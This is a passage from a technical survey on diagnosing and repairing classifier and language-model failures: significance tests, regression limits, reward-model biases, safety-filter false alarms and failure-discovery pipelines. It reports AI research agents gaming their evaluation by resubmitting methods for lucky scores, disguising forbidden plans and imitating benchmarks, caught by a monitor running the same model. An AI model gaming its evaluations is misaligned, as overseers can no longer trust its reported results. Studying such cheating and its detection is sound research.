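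McNemar's original version uses the statistic (F − B)²/(F + B), which is 29.8 for ChartQA and 10.7 for word sorting. It relies on an approximation that works best when many cases have changed, while the exact calculation above errs on the side of caution. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For word sorting, it lowers the p-value to 0.0005. No version helps when very few cases change. With the exact test, four fixed cases and no broken ones give a p-value of 0.06, so a slice needs at least five changed cases to pass at the 5% level.

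Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets is less sensitive than McNemar's test, which pairs the results before and after the change on each example. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions fell by 0.79 percentage points when it was run with less precise arithmetic to save computing. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.00002, while a test that ignored the pairing would have given about 0.04.

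### What the net gain hides

The ChartQA repair produced a net gain of 39 correct answers. A repair that fixed all 65 wrong answers and broke 26 of the 63 right ones would have the same net gain and final accuracy. It would also pass McNemar's test easily, even though about two in five of the old model's correct answers would now be wrong. A significant gain therefore doesn't show that the harm to people who relied on the old model is acceptable, so a release rule needs a separate limit on how many correct answers a repair may break.

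The usual measure is the negative flip rate, the number of broken cases divided by all test cases. It understates the damage when the old version got few cases right. The rate is similar for ChartQA (4.7%) and word sorting (4.0%), but the word-sorting repair broke five of the only 15 cases that the old version got right. Dividing by those 15 cases gives a share of one third, which reflects the damage much better, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 62%.

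Some cases break for reasons unrelated to the repair. Kübler and colleagues found that when they reran an unchanged language model, or ran it on different software or hardware, 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers switched between correct and incorrect. At that rate, noise would change two to four of the 128 ChartQA answers, perhaps half of them from correct to incorrect.

Retraining a whole network can change many of its predictions even when its accuracy stays the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two ResNet-152 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5% of all images without improving overall accuracy. An engineer who retrains a full network to repair it should also retrain it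 without the repair, to see how much of the damage comes from retraining alone.

Yan and colleagues reduced this damage by penalising the new network when its outputs differed from the old network's, with extra weight on images that the old one got right. When both networks had the same architecture, the negative flip rate on ImageNet fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Giving those images more weight in ordinary training worked much less well. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, it raised the negative flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1%.

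The penalty is risky when the fault is a spurious correlation. The old pneumothorax classifier correctly identified many collapsed lungs by detecting chest tubes. Training the new classifier to match those outputs could make it rely on the tubes too.

Abstention also needs a limit, because a classifier may send a person images it would have classified correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) constrains the negative flip rate when adding abstention to a model.

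Counting results by group can reverse the conclusion about whether a repair helped. The invented counts below continue the example of a pneumothorax classifier tested on 1,000 X-rays.

| Group | Right before | Fixed | Broken | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 20 of 40 | 12 | 1 | 31 of 40 |
| Collapsed lung, tube visible | 156 of 160 | 1 | 5 | 152 of 160 |
| No collapse, tube visible | 14 of 20 | 3 | 1 | 16 of 20 |
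| No collapse, no tube | 760 of 780 | 4 | 16 | 748 of 780 |
| All images | 950 of 1,000 | 20 | 23 | 947 of 1,000 |

Overall accuracy falls slightly, so a rule based on it alone would reject this repair. But the repaired classifier catches 11 more of the 40 untreated patients, with a p-value of 0.002 on that slice. It also misses four more patients who already have a tube and raises ten more false alarms. Most doctors would probably accept that trade, but they can only judge it if they see the results for all four groups.

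Enforcing a limit on harm also requires enough data. Among treated patients, one fixed case and five broken ones give a p-value of 0.11 for harm, which is not significant but doesn't show that the repair is safe for them. Even if the repair had broken none of 40 previously correct cases, the true rate of breakage could be as high as 7%. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes at least 149 previously correct cases with none broken.

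### EvalRx's release rule

EvalRx combines these requirements with the diagnosis in one rule. In round t, the current version is v_t, the original is v₀, the hypothesis is h_t and the proposed repair is r_t. Each bold 1 below equals 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't:

$$A_t = \mathbf{1}[\text{Verify}(h_t)]\;\mathbf{1}[\Delta_{\text{target}}(r_t; v_t) > \delta_{\min}]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{non-target}}(r_t; v_t, v_0) \le \rho_{\max}]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{tier}(r_t) \le L_{\max}]$$

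EvalRx promotes the repair only if A_t is 1, which requires all four conditions:

- **Supported diagnosis:** the hypothesis passed the test in its frozen contract.
- **Minimum gain:** on the behaviour it targets, the repair beats the current version by more than δ_min on unseen cases.
- **Limited regressions:** harm elsewhere, measured against both the current and the original version, is no greater than ρ_max.
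- **Limited invasiveness:** the repair belongs to a tier no higher than L_max.

If any condition fails, the current version stays in use and EvalRx records the rejected repair. The operator must set the limits in advance. As written, the third condition covers only harm outside the target. A second limit should cover cases inside the target that were correct before the repair, such as the five word-sorting answers that the repair made wrong.

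The tiers run from the least to the most invasive change. The last column below gives rough equivalents for an image classifier.

| Tier | What changes | Repairs in EvalRx | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The input | New prompts, output formats | Cropping, brightness correction |
| L2 | The program around the model | Several calls, tools, answer checks | Sending some cases to a person |
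| L3 | Internal processing during use | Adjusting attention or activations | Suppressing a feature that responds to tubes |
| L4 | The weights | Fine-tuning, added adapters | Retraining the last layer or the whole network |

EvalRx starts with the lowest tier that could address the diagnosed problem and moves to a higher tier if the repair doesn't work. Repairs in tiers L1 to L3 don't change the weights, so removing the repair restores the old model. An L4 repair creates a new model and requires a person's approval. Most classifier repairs are in L4, even last-layer retraining, which changes only a small part of the network.

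### Why the original version stays in the comparison

Comparing each repair only with the previous version can let a classifier get worse in small steps. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the classifier correctly clears) and lowered the other by no more than five points. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did the reverse. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, but both measures fell by 1.25 points with every two updates.

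A policy that compares each proposed classifier only with the original fails differently, by approving classifiers that are worse than the previous one. In another simulation, the proposed classifiers improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. Once they were well above the original, the policy approved nearly all of them, including those that had declined.

EvalRx uses both comparisons, which prevents the worst failures that either would allow alone. But a group that improved in early rounds could still fall back toward its original accuracy through a series of small permitted drops. The stricter policies in that 2019 study prevent this by comparing each update with every version approved so far. This is easy to do for a classifier, because a computer can run all the stored versions on each new test set.

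Each round also needs fresh confirmation data, because repeated adaptive testing makes a verification set less reliable. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) offers an alternative for hospitals that can't collect a new set each time. Like REUSE, its method reveals only whether an update passed and divides the error allowance among the possible sequences of decisions. It also passes an approved update's allowance on to later tests. In the paper's experiments, the method approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while controlling the error rate.

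### How well EvalRx's repairs worked

Liu and colleagues tested EvalRx on language, vision-language and audio-language models from the Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families. Average accuracy rose in all 12 pairings of model family and modality, by 1.4 to 10.9 points, with a mean of 5.8.

Each pairing covers two to four tasks, and the results for individual tasks are less uniform. Accuracy rose in 14 of 16 model-task combinations for language, 10 of 12 for vision and 6 of 8 for audio. The average gain was 10.8 points on ChartQA but only 1.6 on Spatial457, a test of spatial reasoning. With a different coding agent, accuracy rose in 12 of the 16 language combinations, and the average gain was 5.1 points, versus 4.7 with the first agent.

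The smallest gains may be partly due to chance because a rejected repair counts as no change. If a useless repair changed 20 of 128 answers at random and the rule accepted any net gain above zero, the average reported gain would be about 1.4 points, because net losses would be counted as zero. Requiring a minimum gain reduces this bias, and retesting accepted repairs on fresh cases would remove it. The bias is too small to explain the gain on ChartQA.

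The results also don't show that the diagnosis made the repairs better. An agent that skipped the diagnosis and used the same amount of computing to try out repairs might have done just as well. Liu and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. They also promoted at most one repair for each model and task, so the results don't show whether successive repairs under this rule would add up or undo one another.

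Most of the release procedure also applies to an ordinary classifier. McNemar's test needs only a record of which answers were right, and the data splits, the regression limits and the stored original version all work the same way. The size of the gains doesn't carry over, because the three repairs that Liu and colleagues describe in detail change a prompt or the steps around the model, and an ordinary image classifier has no prompt to rewrite. Its repairs usually change the weights, which can alter answers across the whole dataset, so the limit on regressions matters even more.

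### When a repair works for unknown reasons

One EvalRx repair had Gemma-4-E2B verify its answers on MMAU, the audio benchmark, before committing to them. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 60.2%, with 30 cases fixed and eight broken (p = 0.0002). But EvalRx's tests had supported none of its hypotheses about the model's failures, so the repair fails the first condition of the release rule. Liu and colleagues report it as an empirical repair with an unresolved mechanism.

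There is a good case for shipping such a repair. The gain was measured on unseen cases, and its statistical support doesn't depend on the explanation. Rejecting the repair would leave users with 22 more wrong answers in every 128. Feng, Emerson and Simon point out that regulators judge drugs mainly on efficacy and safety, even when nobody fully understands how they work. A supported diagnosis is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a repair can work for a reason other than the one that inspired it.

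The argument against releasing an unexplained repair is that nobody knows where it will stop working. The confirmation cases usually come from the same source as the exploration cases, so a classifier that has swapped one shortcut for another, as in the Whac-A-Mole experiments, can pass. Testers who know how a repair works also know where to look for harm. For example, if it reduces the classifier's reliance on chest tubes, they can check the results for patients who have one.

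Diagnosing errors with checkable rules may also reduce the damage that repairs cause. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, studied language models that translate problems into formal specifications for a solver. When a language model criticised and rewrote the specifications on its own judgement, it broke 11.8% of the correct ones. Their system, which based each diagnosis on fixed, checkable rules and kept a rewrite only if it reduced the detected errors, broke 1.3%. The two methods differ in both the diagnosis and the acceptance test, so better diagnosis may explain only part of the improvement.

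On balance, a repair that no one can explain should need more testing, but the missing explanation shouldn't always block its release. The drug comparison supports requiring more testing, since drugs go through large trials and 128 benchmark questions are a much weaker test. Shipping the MMAU repair makes sense in a product where users notice mistakes and engineers can remove the repair in minutes. An unexplained repair to an X-ray classifier should first pass tests on data from several hospitals and on every patient group large enough to test, because a missed collapsed lung may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

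### Release checklist

A repair that passes on slices and groups can still leave the classifier badly calibrated. For example, far fewer than 80% of the X-rays that it rates 80% likely to show a pneumothorax may actually show one. Retraining on balanced data often causes this. Suppose half the retraining images show a pneumothorax, but only 5% of the hospital's patients have one. Even if the classifier is well calibrated on the balanced images, its odds will be 19 times too high in the hospital, so an output of 90% would correspond to a true probability of about 32%. Dividing the odds by 19 corrects the error if the balanced images and the hospital's images differ only in prevalence.

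Testing on data from another site shows whether the repair depends on the hospital that supplied the images. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that all six models it covered did worse on outside data, and specificity often dropped the most. The matcher also needs testing on outside data. In *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*, Saiviroonporn, Tongdee and Wongveerasin report that a detector trained elsewhere on general patients had limited success on their own intensive-care X-rays.

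Medical regulators already ask for much of this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes to an AI device so that they don't need a new application for each one. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) calls for a description of the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the plan should include sealed test data from several sites, checks that untargeted performance doesn't degrade, and criteria for rolling back to the old version. The FDA's guiding principles also call for ways to detect and reverse a change that misses its performance criteria.

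The checklist below assumes the team set every limit before opening the confirmation data. A repair that passes still needs approval from the person responsible for the release.

| Check | What to do | Hold the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Slice | Count fixed and broken cases and run McNemar's test | The gain is below the minimum or could easily be chance |
| Other groups | Count broken cases in each group, including groups with several misleading features | Harm exceeds the limit, or a high-risk group is too small to rule it out |
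| Overall accuracy | Compare accuracy, sensitivity and specificity with the current and original versions | The slice improves only because the classifier predicts one class more often |
| Calibration | Compare predicted probabilities with outcomes, overall and on the slice | Doctors or software would act on misleading probabilities |
| Another site | Repeat the comparison on outside data and recheck the matcher there | The gain disappears or new groups get worse |
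| Rollback | Store the old weights, image processing and decision thresholds, and practise restoring them | Nobody can restore the old version quickly |
| Monitoring | Run the old version silently alongside the new one, and label a random sample of cases each month, including ones where they agree | Nobody has the job of reading the results, or no result would trigger a rollback |

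## Applying the procedure to text classifiers and language models

A text classifier, such as one that sorts news stories or flags abusive comments, can go through the same steps as an image classifier. Proposing hypotheses is simpler because a language model can read the misclassified text directly, without a captioner. New test cases are also cheap. In *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote test questions for less than ten cents each, including the cost of checking the answers.

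Keeping labels correct is harder for text than for images. Replacing the background of a bird photograph doesn't change the species, but adding one word to a sentence can change the correct label. "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies" is grammatical, while "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on" is not. A grammar classifier accepted the second sentence, and *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the classifier's systematic errors. Anyone who tests a classifier by rewording its inputs therefore has to check the label again after each change.

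### DISCERN

Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, built a pipeline that describes a text classifier's errors and uses the descriptions to repair it. It has four steps:

1. **Cluster the errors.** The program embeds the validation texts and groups similar ones. It keeps the clusters in which the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate.
2. **Describe each cluster.** GPT-3.5 reads the examples and writes a sentence saying what they have in common.
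3. **Refine the description.** A second language model, Mixtral, judges which examples inside and outside the cluster fit the sentence. GPT-3.5 sees the results and rewrites the sentence, up to five times, until it fits more than 80% of the cluster and less than 20% of the other texts.
4. **Use the description.** GPT-3.5 writes new training examples that fit it. Alternatively, Mixtral picks fitting examples from an unlabelled pool and people label them, which is a form of active learning.

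The limits in the third step are looser than they sound. Suppose a cluster holds 5% of the validation data. A description that barely meets the limits would match texts inside the cluster that make up 4% of all the data, and texts outside it that make up another 19%. Only about one match in six would belong to the cluster, so in active learning, people would spend most of their time labelling texts from outside it.

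Menon and Srivastava tested DISCERN on three datasets: questions sorted by type (TREC), news stories sorted by topic (AG News) and tweets about COVID sorted by sentiment. The classifier was DistilBERT, a language model small enough to run on a phone, trained on 1,500 to 4,000 examples. The table gives its accuracy after they added 1,000 synthetic examples to the training data.

| Source of the synthetic examples | TREC | AG News | COVID tweets |
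|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Cluster examples, no description | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| First description | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
| Refined description | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

Refined descriptions did best on all three datasets, but most of the improvement on TREC and AG News came from adding synthetic data of any kind. On TREC, accuracy rose by 20.7 points, and 19.6 of those points were achieved without a description. The refined description helped most clearly on AG News, where it added 2.8 points to what the cluster examples alone achieved. On the tweets, accuracy was lower with 1,000 synthetic examples (49.1%) than with 500 (51.6%).

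Refinement may also matter less with a better language model. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, the first version scored 86.4% on AG News and the refined version 86.9%. On TREC, the first version scored higher, with 81.1% compared to 79.6%.

These accuracies come from the validation set that also supplied the clusters, so they probably overstate the gains on new text. The same is probably true of the drop in the median error rate within the bad clusters of tweets, from 72.7% to 27.8%. Synthetic examples without a description lowered the median to 31.0%. The comparison between methods is fairer because all of them started from the same clusters.

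Using the descriptions for active learning worked less well. On TREC and the tweets, labelling texts that fitted a description worked better than labelling random ones, but labelling the texts on which the classifier was least confident was usually better than both, especially when people labelled only a few. The descriptions were more useful to people trying to understand the classifier. In a study with 24 participants, those who read a description correctly judged whether a new text belonged to an error cluster 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only examples.

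### Edisa and toxicity filters

An earlier method, Edisa, adapted Domino's mixture model to text. Domino groups examples using the true label and the predicted class, while Edisa uses the classifier's probabilities and their distance from the correct answer. This distance lets Edisa separate near misses from confident mistakes. For example, it is 0.55 for a toxic comment given a 45% probability of being toxic, and 0.98 for one given a 2% probability.

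Hua and colleagues explain a group of errors by testing whether any of 38 features, such as negation, sentence length or a mention of religion, is significantly more common inside the group than outside it. Edisa can also flag likely errors in unlabelled text. A developer can then withhold those predictions, reverse them or have people label the texts.

The method was most useful on toxicity filters, which decide whether a comment is abusive. On a set of comments built around mentions of race, Edisa flagged 1,049 predictions by a classifier based on the language model BERT, and 73.6% of them were wrong. Of the classifier's 1,049 least confident predictions, 48.6% were wrong. Reversing the flagged predictions raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points. The classifier was poor to begin with, since about 40% of a random sample of its predictions were wrong.

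Reversing flagged yes-or-no predictions raises accuracy only if more than half of them are wrong. For a stronger language model, ELECTRA, only 32.6% of the predictions that Edisa flagged on comments about gender were wrong, and reversing them lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Anyone using this repair should first check a labelled sample of the flagged predictions.

### Safety filters

A safety filter classifies requests to a language model, or the model's answers, as harmful or harmless. Many false alarms come from harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a filter that weighs a harmless and a harmful reading of each request before classifying it. The filter wrongly flagged 4.80% of the harmless requests in a test set built around such words.

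*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how false alarms change with the number of suspicious words in a harmless prompt. The false-alarm rate of the filter Granite rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three. These percentages imply 2 and 12 false alarms among 113 prompts each, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. LLaDA-Guard, a filter built on a different kind of language model, raised no false alarms on these prompts.

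A filter that does well on one kind of harmless text may not do well on another. ShieldGemma also raised no false alarms in that test, but *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 filters on prompts, reasoning and final answers, found that the ShieldGemma models blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. PolyGuard-8B's errors on prompts were more balanced, with a false alarm rate of 9.11% and a miss rate of 9.58%.

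Training on misleading examples can reduce such errors, but the examples need to mislead in both directions. If alarming words appear only in harmless training text, a filter may learn to treat them as a sign of safety. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) used GPT-4 to write 3,000 dangerous documents that looked safe, 2,500 safe ones that looked dangerous and 900 borderline cases. As with synthetic images, the final test should use real documents, because GPT-4 wrote about 59% of the final training set in all.

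### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is in effect a classifier that decides which of two responses is better. If r is the score, the probability that it prefers response A to response B is usually

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A systematic error here can spread, because training pushes the language model toward whatever the reward model overrates.

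*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search for biases in reward models. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes attributes that might raise the score. Other models rewrite responses to change one attribute and, as far as possible, nothing else. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The program keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations of them and tests those.

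The final test used unseen prompts and rewriters from three companies. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major benchmark at the time. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 passed. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it in stages, after one sampled response happened to contain a typo. Misspellings and repeated words lowered the score, but extra spaces raised it. In a follow-up test, adding invented details about fictitious events raised the score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred those versions only 15.6% of the time.

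Some biases appear only on one kind of prompt. Formatting an answer as a list had almost no effect on the score across a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 when users asked for how-to guides. It can also be debatable whether a preference is a fault. One confirmed bias was suggesting a mental health professional to people distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice. The verdict depends on the judge's values, so people need to review the confirmed biases before anyone trains them away.

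A search like this can easily miss an attribute that rarely occurs in the sampled responses. Wang and colleagues planted known biases and found that the proposing step worked best when a good share of the responses had the attribute and a good share lacked it.

In *RewardExplainer*, Jingyi He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test each explanation with two edits. Adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring response should raise the score, and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring response should lower the score. They then train a small language model to prefer explanations that pass both tests. For one reward model, this training raised the share of explanations that passed from 32.3% to 48.4%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o.

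The repair adds the suspected bias to the response that people rejected and leaves the preferred response unchanged. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to prefer the better response despite the bias. The retrained model was more robust on tests of reward hacking, in which a response scores well without being good, and largely kept its general ability to judge responses.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) find errors without specifying the types of error in advance. They use the reward model's scores to search for good responses that it rates below bad ones, and for bad responses that it rates above good ones. They start from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model separates most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence training most. They then add the misrated responses to the training data with the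 correct preference.

The retrained reward models were on average less affected by four kinds of superficial wording change, and kept their accuracy on ordinary responses. The method needs no list of suspected biases, but it gives engineers a set of corrected examples instead of a description of the failures, which makes it harder to predict where else the model will fail.

Even good reward models have well-known biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them and found persistent problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as new ones with answer order and the styles of particular models. A simple linear correction to the reward model's internal processing reduced some biases but not others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that fixing a single bias shifts training pressure to other biases, much as removing one visual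 shortcut can strengthen another.

### ProbeLLM: from single failures to failure modes

A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so a tester has to decide how to use a limited number of tests. ProbeLLM divides them between two kinds of search. Macro search looks for new subjects by grouping the questions asked so far, picking a representative from each group and asking a language model for a question on a different topic. Micro search makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the failure recurs.

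The program chooses between the two searches, and then between questions to build on, by giving each option v the priority

$$\frac{E_v}{N_v} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_v}}$$

where N_v is the number of tests spent on that option, E_v is the number that exposed a failure, and N is the number spent on all the options together. The first term favours options that have produced many failures, and the second favours options that have had few tests. Suppose Macro search has found 15 failures in 30 tests and Micro search 4 in 10. With β = 0.5, Macro scores 0.68 and Micro 0.70, so the next test goes to Micro despite its lower failure rate.

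Huang and colleagues took starting questions from five benchmarks and ran 100 tests per benchmark on each of 12 language models. The share of tests used for Macro search ranged from 27% to 82%, and no fixed split worked best.

Turning failures into failure modes takes three more steps. First, GPT-5.2 describes what was wrong with each answer, and the program embeds this description together with the question. Embedding the question alone would tend to group failures by subject, even when one answer had an arithmetic mistake and another a false fact. Second, a clustering algorithm finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures. Third, a language model describes each group after reading typical failures, failures at the group's edge, and the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The correctly answered questions help it avoid describing the failure too broadly.

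For DeepSeek-V3.2, this produced 10 clusters, compared with 4 from the existing benchmarks. In the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure, 32% to 51% of failures fitted no cluster. The search targets hard questions, so the failure rates do not estimate ordinary performance. Each failure mode is still an untested hypothesis.

The reference answers need checking too. The program can run code and search the web to find them, but human reviewers judged only 93.6% of them correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% of the tests based on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions. If 6.4% of those tests had a wrong reference answer and each of these counted as a failure, about 18% of the apparent failures would be false.

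DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 37% of the MMLU-based tests when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, and 63% when the older Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. Huang and colleagues treat the higher rates as evidence of richer failures, but an older model may simply write more questions that are ambiguous or have wrong answers. Having people check each model's questions would settle this.

Training on a mix of failed and correctly answered questions improved two models on error-prone questions that ProbeLLM had found. The gains increased with the number of examples up to about 150 to 200, then levelled off or shrank slightly. Performance on ordinary benchmark questions stayed stable.

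### Agents that repair measurable failures

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner gave the repair step to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery, social bias and claims that a source doesn't support. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, ran them and shared the results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

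The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark b, the measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easiest one. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. A separate check rejected methods that clearly reduced performance in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

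The agents never saw the test questions and had no access to a further benchmark. The leading method beat the original model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and to nearly all the tests in which an automated auditor tried to provoke the failure in conversation. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods optimised on only one did not generalise.

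The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had made proposals. This comparison favours the agents because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The result is better evidence that agents can easily search many methods than that they have better ideas.

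Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In others, agents disguised forbidden plans or built training data to imitate a benchmark. None of these attempts became a reported method.

The results are much less encouraging for failures that nobody can yet measure. The agents always had a precise target, and Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would have nothing to improve without a benchmark. A new or rare failure therefore needs a reliable test first. One proposal is to generate the test from a few recorded examples, which is close to what failure-discovery pipelines do. Results on the hidden benchmarks show that a repair can extend to new tests of a known failure, but not that it prevents a failure nobody has described. The team also checked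 only three abilities for side effects, so a method could damage others without being detected.

### When one model family writes, labels and grades

In ProbeLLM's repair experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote the tests, judged the answers and graded the model during training. The main danger is that one of GPT-5.2's mistakes can pass through every stage. Suppose it finds 100 failures, 18 of which have a wrong reference answer. Training the model to match all 100 references would look like 100 repairs, when it had fixed 82 answers and broken 18 correct ones. GPT-5.2 would also be unlikely to write a test for a mistake it makes itself.

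Using several models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. If every pair of k judges has correlation φ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

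$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

For nine judges, this gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

Changing the type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster graders. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause is uncertain, and some of the disagreement with human labels may come from unclear grading rules or from the human raters.

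*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found no detectable family bias when a DeepSeek model graded other models' answers. The DeepSeek judge scored answers about 0.12 higher than a Gemini judge did, whether or not they came from a DeepSeek model. This suggests that the judge did not favour its own family, but two judges can treat every family equally and still share errors by accepting the same wrong answer.

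DISCERN shows how hard it is to get an independent check. Menon and Srivastava chose a describer and an evaluator from different companies to avoid confirmation bias, but they picked the evaluator, Mixtral, because it agreed best with GPT-4, which comes from the same company as the describer. Similarly, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as both researcher and monitor, so their 2.4% covers only the cheating that this model could recognise.

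Answers that don't come from the models are a stronger safeguard. A program can run code against fixed tests or check a calculation, and people can label a random sample of the confirmation data without seeing the models' verdicts. As in label correction, the sample has to include cases on which all the judges agree, since many of the 51 items that all nine got wrong may be among them.

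## How well published pipelines find known failures

To evaluate a discovery method, researchers need a classifier whose failures they already know. They can use photographs with a built-in spurious correlation, generate synthetic images in which they control every feature, or ask experts to list the failures of existing models.

### Benchmarks with known failures

Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++ are common benchmarks for spurious correlations. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, set them up as follows.

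| Benchmark | Task | Misleading link in the training images | Training images | True slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 95% of backgrounds match the bird | 4,795 | 2 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | 98% of the men are not blond | 162,770 | 1 |
| NICO++ | Six categories, such as birds and plants | Each category appears mostly in one of six settings | 7,839 to 9,349 | 30 |

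The true slices are the combinations that break the link, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. NICO++ is the hardest of the three because every category has five unusual settings to find. Researchers can set the strength of its link to 75%, 90% or 95%.

A correlation in the data doesn't always make the classifier fail. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) leaves out CelebA because its CLIP model was no less accurate on blond men. A classifier can also have weaknesses that nobody planted, so the list of true slices may be incomplete.

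Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, solved the second problem with synthetic pictures. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, draws coloured shapes and trains a small network to detect whether a picture contains a square. To plant a failure on pictures with both a square and a circle, for example, the program gives all such training pictures the wrong label. The trained networks were close to 0% accurate on the kinds of picture that had been mislabelled and about 99% accurate on the rest, so they had almost no failures besides the planted ones. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) later used SpotCheck to test its method.

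GESD, the benchmark published with *GH-ESD*, starts from real errors instead. The errors came from running four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines each object, on about 12,000 images of street scenes, faces and everyday objects. Three experienced researchers studied the pooled errors and defined 42 failure hypotheses, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours, or about 36 per hypothesis, matching errors to the hypotheses and correcting the outlines.

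### What precision at 10 measures

Most comparisons report precision at 10. For each true slice S_i, the program counts how many of the ten top-ranked examples in each returned group Ŝ_j belong to the slice, and keeps the best group. It then averages over the l true slices:

$$\text{Precision at 10} = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \max_{j} \frac{\left| \text{top}_{10}(\hat{S}_j) \cap S_i \right|}{10}$$

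Four of the 21 detection failures in GESD show how this works for *GH-ESD*.

| True failure | Examples | Best-matching hypothesis | Correct in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumpster mistaken for a truck | 604 | Dumpsters or large bins that look like a truck | 10 |
| Person in a car missed | 249 | Out-of-focus person | 9 |
| Blurry face missed | 2,265 | Faces with motion blur | 5 |
| Stroller mistaken for a bicycle | 33 | Folding bicycle | 2 |

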